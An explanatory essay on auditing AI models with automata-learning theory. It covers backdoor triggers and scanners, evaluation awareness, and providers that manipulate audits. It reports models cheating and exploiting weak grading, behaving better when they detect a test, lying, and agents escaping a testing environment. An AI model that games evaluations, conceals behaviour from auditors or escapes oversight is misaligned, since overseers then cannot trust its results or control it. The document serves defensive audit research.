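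Angluin's method can learn a rule with *m* alternatives and *n* features using at most *m* + 1 equivalence queries and *mn* membership queries. For 5 alternatives and 40 features, that is at most 6 equivalence queries and 200 membership queries, although the features can occur in about a trillion combinations.

The auditor doesn't need a teacher to find a first violation. She can send one message with all 40 features. If the assistant refuses, a monotone rule guarantees that it refuses every other combination too, so one probe is enough to confirm that it never complies. If it complies, she can reduce the message to a minimal trigger with at most 40 more probes.

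Finding every alternative is harder. Angluin constructed monotone rules whose features come in pairs. The model complies whenever a message contains both features of any pair, or one particular feature from every pair. The auditor can look for this last alternative only with messages that contain exactly one feature from each pair, and each message tests a single candidate. With 20 pairs, she may need more than a million queries if the teacher confirms or rejects her hypotheses but gives no counterexamples. With counterexamples, 22 equivalence queries and 840 membership queries are enough.

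The shortcut also fails if features exclude one another, since no message can be wholly in French and wholly in German. A combination lock is not monotone either, because each position holds only one symbol. The shortcut doesn't work if a trigger requires something to be absent, such as any mention of a supervisor. For rules that may require absences, Angluin and Kharitonov showed, under a cryptographic assumption, that if efficient prediction is possible with membership queries, it is also possible without them.

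### Do trained behaviours resemble locks?

Most triggers that researchers have planted in language models don't have to be matched exactly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes them as "fuzzy". If the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a fragment such as "DEPLO" may also work. In some of the models Microsoft tested, a single token of the trigger was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger set off the harmful behaviour. A response to part of a trigger helps an auditor in the same way that learning which parts of a combination are right helps a lock-picker, who then needs 200 attempts instead of 10 trillion.

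However, fuzziness depends on the trigger and the training. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) planted different triggers in separate copies of Qwen3-8B, a language model. With short triggers, the behaviour often occurred even when the trigger was absent, including when the trigger phrase was rare in ordinary text. With long, structured triggers, behaviour differed cleanly between prompts with and without the trigger, which makes these triggers more like locks.

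An attacker can also train a model not to respond to near misses. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tests one such model, which quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter but not when a user merely mentions the books. The researchers trained a second model to copy the first model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then measured where the two still differed. On one of their measures, true triggers stood out by 204 standard deviations and near misses by 3.7, so the near misses were detectable even though the model had learned not to act on them. But for two of the other three backdoors that the researchers trained themselves, near misses stood out by less than one standard deviation on the same measure.

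Triggers may leave such traces because training reuses components that the model already has. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied triggers that make a model switch languages. They examined attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Depending on the model, three to six of the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language.

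Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a theoretical reason to doubt that training can install cryptographic locks. In data poisoning, an attacker adds training examples in which inputs with the trigger receive the harmful response. If secret information enters the training only through the labels of these examples, the training procedure has to learn the trigger rule from them. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, poisoning of this kind can't install it.

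Kaneko tested this on four language models with rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the poisoned models applied it to new lists with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders' reconstructions of it were 85–93% accurate. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights, as some cryptographic functions do, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The poisoned models had largely memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

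This doesn't rule out ordinary passwords. Poisoning can easily install one, and a defender who has seen it in use can learn it at once, but an auditor who has never seen it still has Angluin's 2ⁿ candidates to search. Kaneko stresses that obtaining representative examples of the trigger is a separate problem. In one experiment, the backdoor required up to ten particular strings to appear together, which is a monotone rule with one alternative. A tool that used the model's weights to search for trigger examples worked well for one or two strings, but with ten, most runs failed to collect enough good examples. The auditor in the courier example had an easier task because she already had a list of the relevant features.

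Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the weights directly or tampers with the randomness of training. All the evidence here concerns planted triggers. Accidental faults are probably less like locks, since nobody designed them to be hard to find, but these experiments didn't test that.

Access to the weights can greatly shorten the search for a password. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared the weights of small backdoored models with those of the original model and a few harmless variants, and ranked every token by how unusually the changes affected it. One trigger, "Quartz ledger:", was four tokens long. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length, but Khilar's method ranked "ledger" first without running the suspect model. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors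 in two kinds of model.

Microsoft's scanner also needs the weights. It gets the model to repeat fragments of its poisoned training data, then tests those fragments as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed harmful outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, but it may miss a trigger if the attacker has suppressed the model's response to similar inputs. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence that their own model had memorised its poisoned training data.

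Attackers can adapt to this kind of access too. Khilar trained eight models to keep the trigger's score low while they learned the backdoor. The method failed on all eight, and the backdoor worked as well as before. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but the method reports only the highest score overall, and other tokens now scored higher elsewhere.

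## What if the model or its provider answers to suit the audit?

The guarantees so far assume that the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. She may not, because the model may react to signs of a test, or the provider (the company that runs the model) may change the answers or the model itself. If the model is reacting, the auditor can choose inputs that look less like a test. If the provider is dishonest, she needs evidence of a kind the provider can't tailor to the audit.

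### Signs of a test are part of the input

A language model responds only to its input, so if it behaves differently in tests, something in the input must reveal the test. This could be an implausible company name, a file that looks too convenient, or the wording of the auditor's messages. The target is still a fixed function of the input, so Angluin's theory still applies. The auditor's mistake is to use an alphabet that leaves out something the model responds to.

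The example assistant grants a forbidden request after two claims in a row, where *a* is a claim and *b* is any other message. We can add a third symbol, *t*, for a message that looks like part of a test. Once the modified assistant receives *t*, it refuses everything for the rest of the session.

| State | What has happened | Next after *a* | Next after *b* | Next after *t* | Grants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
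| 0 (start) | no claim in the latest message | 1 | 0 | T | no |
| 1 | one claim | 2 | 0 | T | no |
| 2 | two or more claims in a row | 2 | 0 | T | yes |
| T | a sign of testing at some point | T | T | T | no |

Suppose the auditor's software opens every session with a line that reveals the test, and she hasn't noticed. When she thinks she is trying *aa*, the model receives *taa* and refuses. It refuses all her other probes too, so L\* stops with one state and the verdict "never grants". Random sampling and the W-method would both confirm this however many tests she ran, because every session starts in state T. Her automaton is wrong for ordinary users because it describes only sessions that begin with *t*.

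If she puts *t* in the alphabet and can also run sessions without it, L\* finds all four states, given a truthful teacher. The first counterexample, *aa*, leads to a three-state hypothesis that treats *t* like an ordinary message and so predicts a grant after *taa*. The assistant refuses *taa*, which becomes the second counterexample. With these two counterexamples, Angluin's original version of L\* needs 45 membership queries and 3 equivalence queries, compared with 11 and 2 for the assistant that ignores signs of testing.

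The refusal of *taa* is the observation that shows the assistant responds to the test sign. An auditor who looks only for misbehaviour would probably take it as good news, so auditors should also follow up cases where a model behaves better than they predicted.

In practice, nobody can list every sign of an audit that a model might notice, but the auditor can at least run the same probe with and without each sign she suspects.

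### How much one sign can matter

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes an experiment of this kind with two of Anthropic's models. The task tempted the model to cheat by taking a shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
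|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An auditor who always included the line would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating on this task by a factor of about five. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Other observations in the same post suggest that the problem isn't limited to explicit announcements. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments that peralice's group had built to tempt models. Its cheating rate across them averaged about 10%, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 seems to lie and to exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5.

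### How often models recognise tests

Anthropic now measures evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, with tools that read the model's internal activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with the model. An investigator with these tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

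cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, in either direction or size. Without one, an auditor can't correct her results. Suppose 2% of transcripts show misconduct, and awareness suppressed all misconduct in the 43%. If those transcripts were otherwise like the rest, the true rate would be 2/0.57, or about 3.5%. But a model may be most likely to recognise a test when the opportunity for misconduct is most blatant. The suppressed cases could then be much more numerous, and also the most serious.

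Reading what the model writes is a poor substitute for such measurements. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations after prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used the average difference to score other prompts. They then gave the models messages from real users and questions from an honesty benchmark.

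For every model, the score at the best layer separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that a random example of one kind scores higher than a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least 93.9% of each model's replies to the benchmark showed no sign of awareness, and the internal score barely predicted which replies did. Benchmark questions also differ from everyday messages in topic and style, so the separation is better evidence that the models noticed a difference than that they inferred they were being tested.

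Asking the model directly whether a transcript is a test can also mislead an auditor. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the model may correctly say yes without having recognised the test while it was answering the original prompt.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

Experiments conflict on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted models' internal test awareness, and the size and direction of the effect on safety-relevant behaviour differed between models. But when Knecht and colleagues (2026) added or removed statements of awareness in open-weight reasoning models,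 the answers changed little, if at all.

The disagreement may arise partly because recognising a test and reacting to it are separate abilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues (2026), who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. In the automaton above, a model that recognises *t* but ignores it needs no state T, and the auditor can leave the symbol out. A high rate of recognition is therefore a warning, and she needs the comparison with and without the sign to know whether recognition changes the model's answers.

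An auditor with access to the model's internals can also try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Hua and colleagues knew what they had trained into the model, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model has no such reference for checking that the adjusted behaviour matches the model's ordinary behaviour.

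Sometimes the tests can't settle the question. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The same doubt affects the overall safety arguments that companies build from such tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means models acting on aims their developers did not intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated this risk "low" in high-stakes settings, up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic argues in part that its alignment assessment would probably have revealed severe misalignment that pervaded a model's behaviour. It also lists as a limitation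 that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that the "low" risk rating was probably right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their doubt about the methods makes the rating weaker evidence, just as a clean result is less reassuring when the search often misses hidden behaviours.

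Jurkovic and colleagues at METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

### When the provider changes the answers

Outside the field of language models, companies have already adapted to their auditors. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted what they turned up. The regulators' searches then made the platform look better than it would have looked to its users.

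Angluin's teacher answers queries about one fixed target. A provider may break this assumption by using one function for the auditor and another for everyone else, or by replacing the model after the audit. Membership queries to the provider alone cannot reveal which function users get, so any defence has to restrict what the provider can do or bring in outside information.

### Manipulation-proof auditing

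Yan and Zhang's framework for active fairness auditing limits the harm a provider could do by switching models after the audit, but doesn't prevent the switch. It assumes that the provider answers the audit with its real model and may then switch to any other model in the hypothesis class that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. The auditor could detect a switch to a model that answers differently by repeating her queries.

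The audit is manipulation-proof if all the models consistent with the answers have nearly the same value for the property the auditor measures. Yan and Zhang's auditor uses the same test to decide when to stop.

In an invented example, four people apply for a loan. Alice and Adam belong to group A, and Bella and Ben to group B. The property is the approval gap, group A's approval rate minus group B's. The provider's model approves Alice and Bella and refuses Adam and Ben, so the gap is zero.

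The auditor has two queries and asks about Alice and Bella. If the provider may use any model at all, it can still decide Adam's and Ben's cases as it likes:

| Adam | Ben | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| refused | refused | 0 |
| approved | refused | +50 points |
| refused | approved | −50 points |
| approved | approved | 0 |

The auditor correctly found that the model treated Alice and Bella equally, but the provider can switch to a model with a gap of 50 points in either direction without contradicting any answer the auditor received. The gap can therefore be anywhere in a 100-point range.

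Suppose the auditor knows that the model approves everyone whose credit score is above some cutoff, and that the scores are 80 for Alice, 70 for Bella, 60 for Adam and 50 for Ben. Only five models are possible. The table shows the width of the range that remains after different queries.

| Queries | Any model possible | Cutoff known |
|---|---|---|
| none | 200 points | 50 points |
| Alice and Bella | 100 points | 50 points |
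| Bella and Adam | 100 points | 0 |
| all four | 0 | 0 |

If she knows there is a cutoff, asking about Bella and Adam tells her every decision, because an approval at 70 and a refusal at 60 determine the other two. If any model is possible, either pair of queries leaves the same range.

### Very flexible models

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that this is a general rule. If the hypothesis class contains every possible function, the width of the remaining range, as a fraction, is

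2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried)

If the auditor queries one of the two applicants in each group, the formula gives 2 − (½ + ½) = 1, or 100 points, as in the example. The result doesn't depend on which applicants she chose or what the answers were, so random sampling with the same number from each group gives exactly the same protection as any active method. The same is true for an auditor who doesn't know the hypothesis class, because she can't rule out any function.

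The protection is also weak. If she queries 10% of each group, the range is still 180 points wide out of a possible 200. A language model can have so many different conversations that any audit covers almost none of them, and the guarantee then rules out almost nothing.

Real models can't fit every pattern, so Godinot and colleagues extended the result to classes that can fit any labels on a limited set of inputs while staying accurate elsewhere. Here too, their limit on what an audit can guarantee depends only on how many people the auditor queries in each group. They also tested linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees on three tabular datasets, with random audits of 10% of the inputs. The more easily a class could fit arbitrary labels, the wider the range it left to a manipulative provider. On two of the datasets, that range approached the full 200 points.

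This result concerns what a provider could do later. A random sample can still accurately measure the approval gap of the model that answered it. The theorem also assumes the provider can choose the worst consistent model, but a real provider wants its model to be useful too. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should get more than black-box access.

### Comparing the answers with private data

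The framework above doesn't cover a provider that recognises the audit and sends the auditor false answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies whether an auditor can detect this if she already knows the right answers to many of her questions. She measures how often the provider's answers disagree with her labelled data and suspects manipulation if that rate exceeds a threshold.

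The data must be private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a provider that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. The auditor must consider at least some fair models plausible, or she would not need an audit. The provider can therefore answer as one of those models would.

The provider can also change some answers undetected when the auditor uses private data, because the auditor has to allow for the mistakes an unmanipulated model makes. Suppose the auditor asks about 500 people in each group and accepts up to 150 errors, and the provider's real model makes 100. The provider can then make 50 correct answers wrong and stay within the limit. If all 50 concern the same group, the measured gap between the groups changes by 10 percentage points.

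In experiments with census data and photographs of celebrities, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When they increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a provider could hide shrank to zero in only one of four cases. The task in that case was to recognise whether a person was smiling. This is easy enough that honest models all perform about equally well, so the auditor could set a strict threshold.

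The method also assumes that the auditor's threshold never rejects an honest provider. In the paper's model, she cannot detect the manipulation if her labelled data show no gap between the groups, because removing the gap from the answers never moves them further from her labels.

### Hiding the queries from the provider

A provider that knows which questions matter can hide unfairness by changing only a few answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 people, half from each group, changing two answers is enough to hide one percentage point of unfairness. The auditor can include canaries, which are queries whose true answers she already knows, for example from using the provider's public service as an ordinary customer. But with five canaries that the provider can't recognise, she would catch two changed answers only about 2.5% of the time.

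Their 2026 protocol makes the provider answer before it knows what the auditor will read.

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate queries.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor retrieves a random subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.

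To pass reliably, a dishonest provider now has to remove the unfairness from the whole candidate set, with a margin in case the random subset looks worse than the full set. In the experiments, the provider tried to hide half of its gap, and the auditor had 50 canaries. The figures are consistent with each canary having an 80% chance of going unrecognised.

| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Detected | Answers changed, hidden queries | Detected |
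|---|---|---|---|---|
| reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 68% | 156 of 2,778 | 90% |
| credit-card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 20% | 152 of 13,500 | 36% |
| hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 1.5% | 26 of 36,450 | 2.8% |

Detection depends on the share of answers changed, which doubles from 2.8% to 5.6% in the first row. In the last row, the smaller group makes up only 8% of the data, so changing a few answers is enough to shift its average, and canaries rarely detect so few changes.

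The higher detection rates apply to a cautious provider. The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with the desired probability, but fewer might also be enough. In the first row, a provider willing to accept a roughly even chance of failing the audit would need only about 78 changes. That is again 2.8% of the answers, so the canaries would catch the provider no more often than in an ordinary audit.

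The provider also knows the candidate set, so it could make the model behave well on that set and badly elsewhere. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the set represents real use. For L\*, the set would have to contain every sequence the auditor might want to query. With two message types there are 2,047 sequences of up to ten messages, which is feasible, but with 20 types there are more than 10 trillion.

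### Detecting dishonest answers

An auditor with more than black-box access can look for signs of dishonesty in the model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as detectors and measured how well they worked with different amounts of access.

In one task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and chose each substitute to reverse the verdict with similar confidence. A single yes-or-no prediction carries no information about which input produced it, so the AUROC of detectors that saw only these predictions stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of the detectors' size or the number of queries.

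On average, access to the model's numerical confidence raised the AUROC by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, adding the middle layer changed almost nothing, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because early layers keep details of the input that later ones discard. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data brought little improvement.

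In another task, the detectors looked for lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 example transcripts but without access to hidden layers. It was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, and 0.99 with 3,000 transcripts and full access.

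The detectors did much worse on other kinds of lie, with an average AUROC of 0.67 even with full access and all the data. For one kind, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer than it does in neutral conditions, the detectors for two of the models did no better than chance. Training on more data often made the detectors slightly worse on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have learned features specific to the original setting, such as traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie she is looking for, so her results will probably be closer to 0.67 than to 0.99.

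These detectors also need the provider to hand over genuine activations, and providers decide how much auditors can see. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they could make no membership queries about it.

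## What if the model changes during or after the audit?

L\* needs a fixed target and a fresh start for every query. In an audit, the probes may change the system, for instance when an agent saves a note or deletes a file. The provider may also update the model during or after the audit.

### What a reset has to undo

For a chatbot without memory, opening a new conversation is a complete reset. If the chatbot keeps notes about its users, the auditor also has to delete those or use a new account. To reset an agent, she has to restore everything it can read, including its files, its saved memories and its records on any website it has used. She can run the agent on a virtual machine and return to a saved copy of the machine before each query. But she can't take back an e-mail that a real person has received, so she has to simulate the recipients, and the model may detect the simulation.

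Without resets, an answer depends on the probes that came before it. If the auditor sends the two-claims assistant the same claim twice in one conversation, she gets a no and then a yes. Repeating the query and taking a majority vote, as she would for random variation, makes things worse, because every further claim also gets a yes.

### Homing sequences

Rivest and Schapire gave the first provably effective algorithms for learning an automaton without resets. Their learner uses a homing sequence, a fixed series of messages whose replies reveal which state the machine has ended up in, whatever state it started from. Every finite automaton has one. In the example, a single claim is enough:

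| State before the claim | Reply | State after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no claim in the latest message) | refuses | 1 |
| 1 (one claim) | grants | 2 |
| 2 (two or more claims in a row) | grants | 2 |

A refusal means the assistant is now in state 1, and a grant means it is in state 2. The auditor can't choose which state results, so she keeps a separate observation table for each. Before every query, she sends the homing sequence, looks at the reply, and continues with the table for that reply. Each table treats its state as the starting state, and the audit ends when one of them produces a correct automaton.

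The auditor doesn't have to know a homing sequence in advance. *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification* (Easwaran, 2005) explains how she can build one from contradictions. She begins with the empty sequence, so she treats the assistant as being in the same state whenever its last reply was a refusal. Sooner or later she sends *a* after a refusal and gets a no one time and a yes another. Two different states must have looked alike, and *a* distinguishes them. She adds *a* to the homing sequence, discards her tables and starts again. With *n* states, this can happen at most *n* − 1 times. In general, the learner finds the contradictions by random re-testing, so it succeeds with high probability but not certainty.

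Even with a known homing sequence, the auditor may need *n* tables instead of one. For the invented audit with 50 states, the limit rises from 52,850 membership queries to about 2.6 million, which would take ten months at ten seconds each. Running the homing sequence before each query can add as many as 2,401 messages per query. If she also has to find the sequence, Easwaran's bound on the total number of messages grows roughly with the sixth power of *n*, so doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by about 64.

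An agent with lasting memory breaks two of the method's conditions. First, the learner must be able to get from every state to every other state. Suppose that after granting a request, the assistant saves a note that this user impersonates administrators, and refuses everything from then on. The auditor sees one grant and can never find out whether *aba* would also have worked, because no message can return the assistant to a state in which it grants requests. Second, the set of states must be fixed and finite. An agent that adds every interaction to a permanent log never returns to an earlier state, so the auditor can't try two different tests from the same point. Restoring a saved copy of the agent solves both problems.

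The method also still needs someone to supply counterexamples. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* removes this requirement for automata in which a random walk soon visits every state. The learner sends random messages until it has passed through all the states, then uses that walk to choose its later queries. With two equally likely message types, reaching the two-claims assistant's granting state takes six messages on average. If the assistant yields only after ten claims, the average rises to 2,046, and with 20 equally likely message types it rises to almost 11 trillion. The random walk is therefore impractical for the rare triggers that concern a safety auditor most.

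### When an update contradicts the table

Resets don't help if the provider replaces the model. Suppose the auditor has finished her table for the two-claims assistant, and the provider then updates the assistant so that it yields only after three claims in a row. When she submits her three-state automaton in an equivalence query, the teacher returns the counterexample *aa*, which the assistant now refuses.

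Angluin's original procedure adds the counterexample and its prefixes as upper rows, but ε, *a* and *aa* are upper rows already. The cell for *aa* holds the old yes, so the table is still closed and consistent. L\* makes no further queries before proposing the same automaton again, and this can repeat forever. Rivest and Schapire's binary search fails too. It needs the answer for the counterexample to differ from the answer for the representative history of the state the counterexample reaches, but here both sequences are *aa*.

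The proof that L\* terminates requires each new hypothesis to agree with both the stored answers and the counterexample, which is impossible when the counterexample contradicts the stored answers. If the provider kept alternating between the two versions of the model, there would be no limit on the number of counterexamples.

The learner could replace the stored answer, as Angluin's LearnAnyway does when a teacher makes mistakes. That would be enough here because only one of the 11 stored answers has changed. After a larger update, the learner might need a separate counterexample for each outdated answer.

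An update during an audit can also leave no trace in the table. If the provider had made this change after the seventh of the 11 queries, both versions would have given the same answers to the last four (*ba*, *aba*, *aaaa* and *aaba*). The auditor would have finished with a consistent description of the version that the provider had already replaced.

### Reusing an old automaton

After an update, the auditor could use the old automaton as a guide to the new system. This method, called adaptive automata learning, takes fewer queries than starting again.

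Ferreira, van Heerdt and Silva (2022), in *Tree-Based Adaptive Model Learning*, keep a tree of follow-up tests like the one in TTT. After an update, their algorithm runs each state's representative history through the tree again. If the history no longer arrives at its own place, the algorithm removes that state, and then it continues learning from what remains. The two old follow-up tests, the empty one and *a*, give these results for the updated assistant:

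| Representative history | Old answers | New answers | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | keeps the state |
| *a* | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | removes it |
| *aa* | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | removes it |

Only the starting state survives, so the auditor saves almost no queries in this example. She would save more if most histories still led to the same kind of state after the update. Ferreira and colleagues tested their algorithm on random automata to which they made a few changes or added a three-state feature. It needed 25–30% fewer queries than the best earlier adaptive algorithm. However, it has to be told when the change happened. It also sometimes made no progress at first, because random tests took a while to find a counterexample to a hypothesis that was already nearly right.

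In the table's new answers, the history *aa* has the pattern 0, 1, which used to belong to *a*. This method overlooks that the state "one more claim will work" still exists but takes one more message to reach. *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) presents an extension of L# that uses such similarities. The algorithm compares the states it has found so far with those of the old automaton by how they respond, rather than by how the learner reached them. It then reuses the follow-up tests that separated the matching old states. If no old state matches exactly, it uses the one that agrees on the most inputs.

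In their experiments, this reduced the number of inputs by up to two orders of magnitude compared with earlier methods. The algorithm uses the old automaton only to help choose queries, and every answer comes from the new system. A misleading old automaton can therefore waste queries but can't add false answers to the record.

An auditor who has already learned several versions of a system can first check whether the current one is among them. Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues do this for network software in *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026). They run a fingerprint, a short list of sequences that distinguishes all the known versions. If one version fits, they check it with a larger conformance test, and they learn a new automaton only if the check fails.

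They tried this on 596 implementations of the security protocol TLS. These implementations behave in 22 different ways, each described by an automaton, and they gave the algorithm 11 of the 22 automata at the start.

| Method | Wrongly identified | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| learning every implementation from scratch | 32.9% | 14.2 million |
| fingerprint, conformance test, and learning if needed | 0.7% | 3.5 million |

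Learning from scratch did badly because its conformance tests often failed to detect a wrong hypothesis. Using the fingerprint alone was worse. It reported no match for only 2.2% of implementations, and 45.9% of its matches were wrong. A fingerprint can tell known versions apart, but an unknown version usually gives the same answers as one of them. An auditor who repeats a few old probes after an update could likewise mistake the changed model for the old one.

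### How slowly a target has to move

Some systems change gradually, for example through continual retraining. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, asked how fast a target can change before a learner can no longer track it. In their model, the learner sees one random labelled example at a time and must keep its error rate below ε. Between examples, the target may change its label on at most a fraction Δ of inputs.

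Their algorithm forgets old examples and picks the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest recent ones. A rough calculation shows how much movement it can tolerate. Let *d* be the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner needs about *d*/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε. While it collects them, the target can move by Δ · *d*/ε. The oldest examples are still useful only if this movement is below about ε, which gives

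Δ ≲ ε²/*d*

Helmbold and Long proved that their algorithm tolerates this rate up to a logarithmic factor. They also proved that no algorithm, even with unlimited computing power, can tolerate a rate higher than a constant times ε²/*d* for linear classifiers or for rectangular regions.

With *d* = 20 and ε = 1%, the tolerable rate of change is about five inputs in a million per example. An auditor who runs a probe every ten seconds could then keep up with a model that changes its answers on about 4% of inputs each day. To halve her error rate, she would have to probe four times as often, or the model would have to change a quarter as fast.

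The measure of movement has the same weakness as the PAC guarantee. An update that adds a trigger found in one input in a billion moves the target by one billionth, and a learner that never detects the trigger still meets the criterion.

Providers also switch between complete versions, for instance when they try out a new model and then go back to the old one. *Learning switching concepts* (Blum and Chalasani, 1992) studies targets that alternate between a few fixed rules. One result covers two rules of the form "comply if the message has at least one of these features". An adversary controls both the switches and the examples, and the learner may also make queries. With high probability, the learner's mistakes and queries total at most the number of switches plus a fixed polynomial in the number of features. After the initial learning, each switch therefore adds at most about one mistake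 or query, whereas an auditor who started again after every switch would have to repeat all the learning each time. For the two versions of the example assistant, a single run of *aa* shows which one is active.

### Detecting silent changes

An auditor often doesn't know that an update has happened. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that regulators who assess a model once assume the provider will keep serving the same model, and have no practical way to check. In 2025, xAI's Grok ran with altered standing instructions on three occasions. The company blamed the changes on rogue employees and a bad update.

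Their method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between requests, so the auditor collects ten samples at each of two times and compares each token's average log probability. She then repeatedly splits the 20 samples into two groups at random. If the random groups almost never differ as much as the real ones, the model has probably changed. Training changes weights throughout a model, so even a prompt unrelated to the training can reveal the change. The method could detect a single step of ordinary training on one example, but it was much less sensitive to LoRA, a form of training that makes far smaller changes.

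*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for model changes that needs only the text of the reply. The test doesn't use log probabilities because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. The test uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it alternates between the two. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie and stops the alternation. To find border inputs, the auditor sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer.

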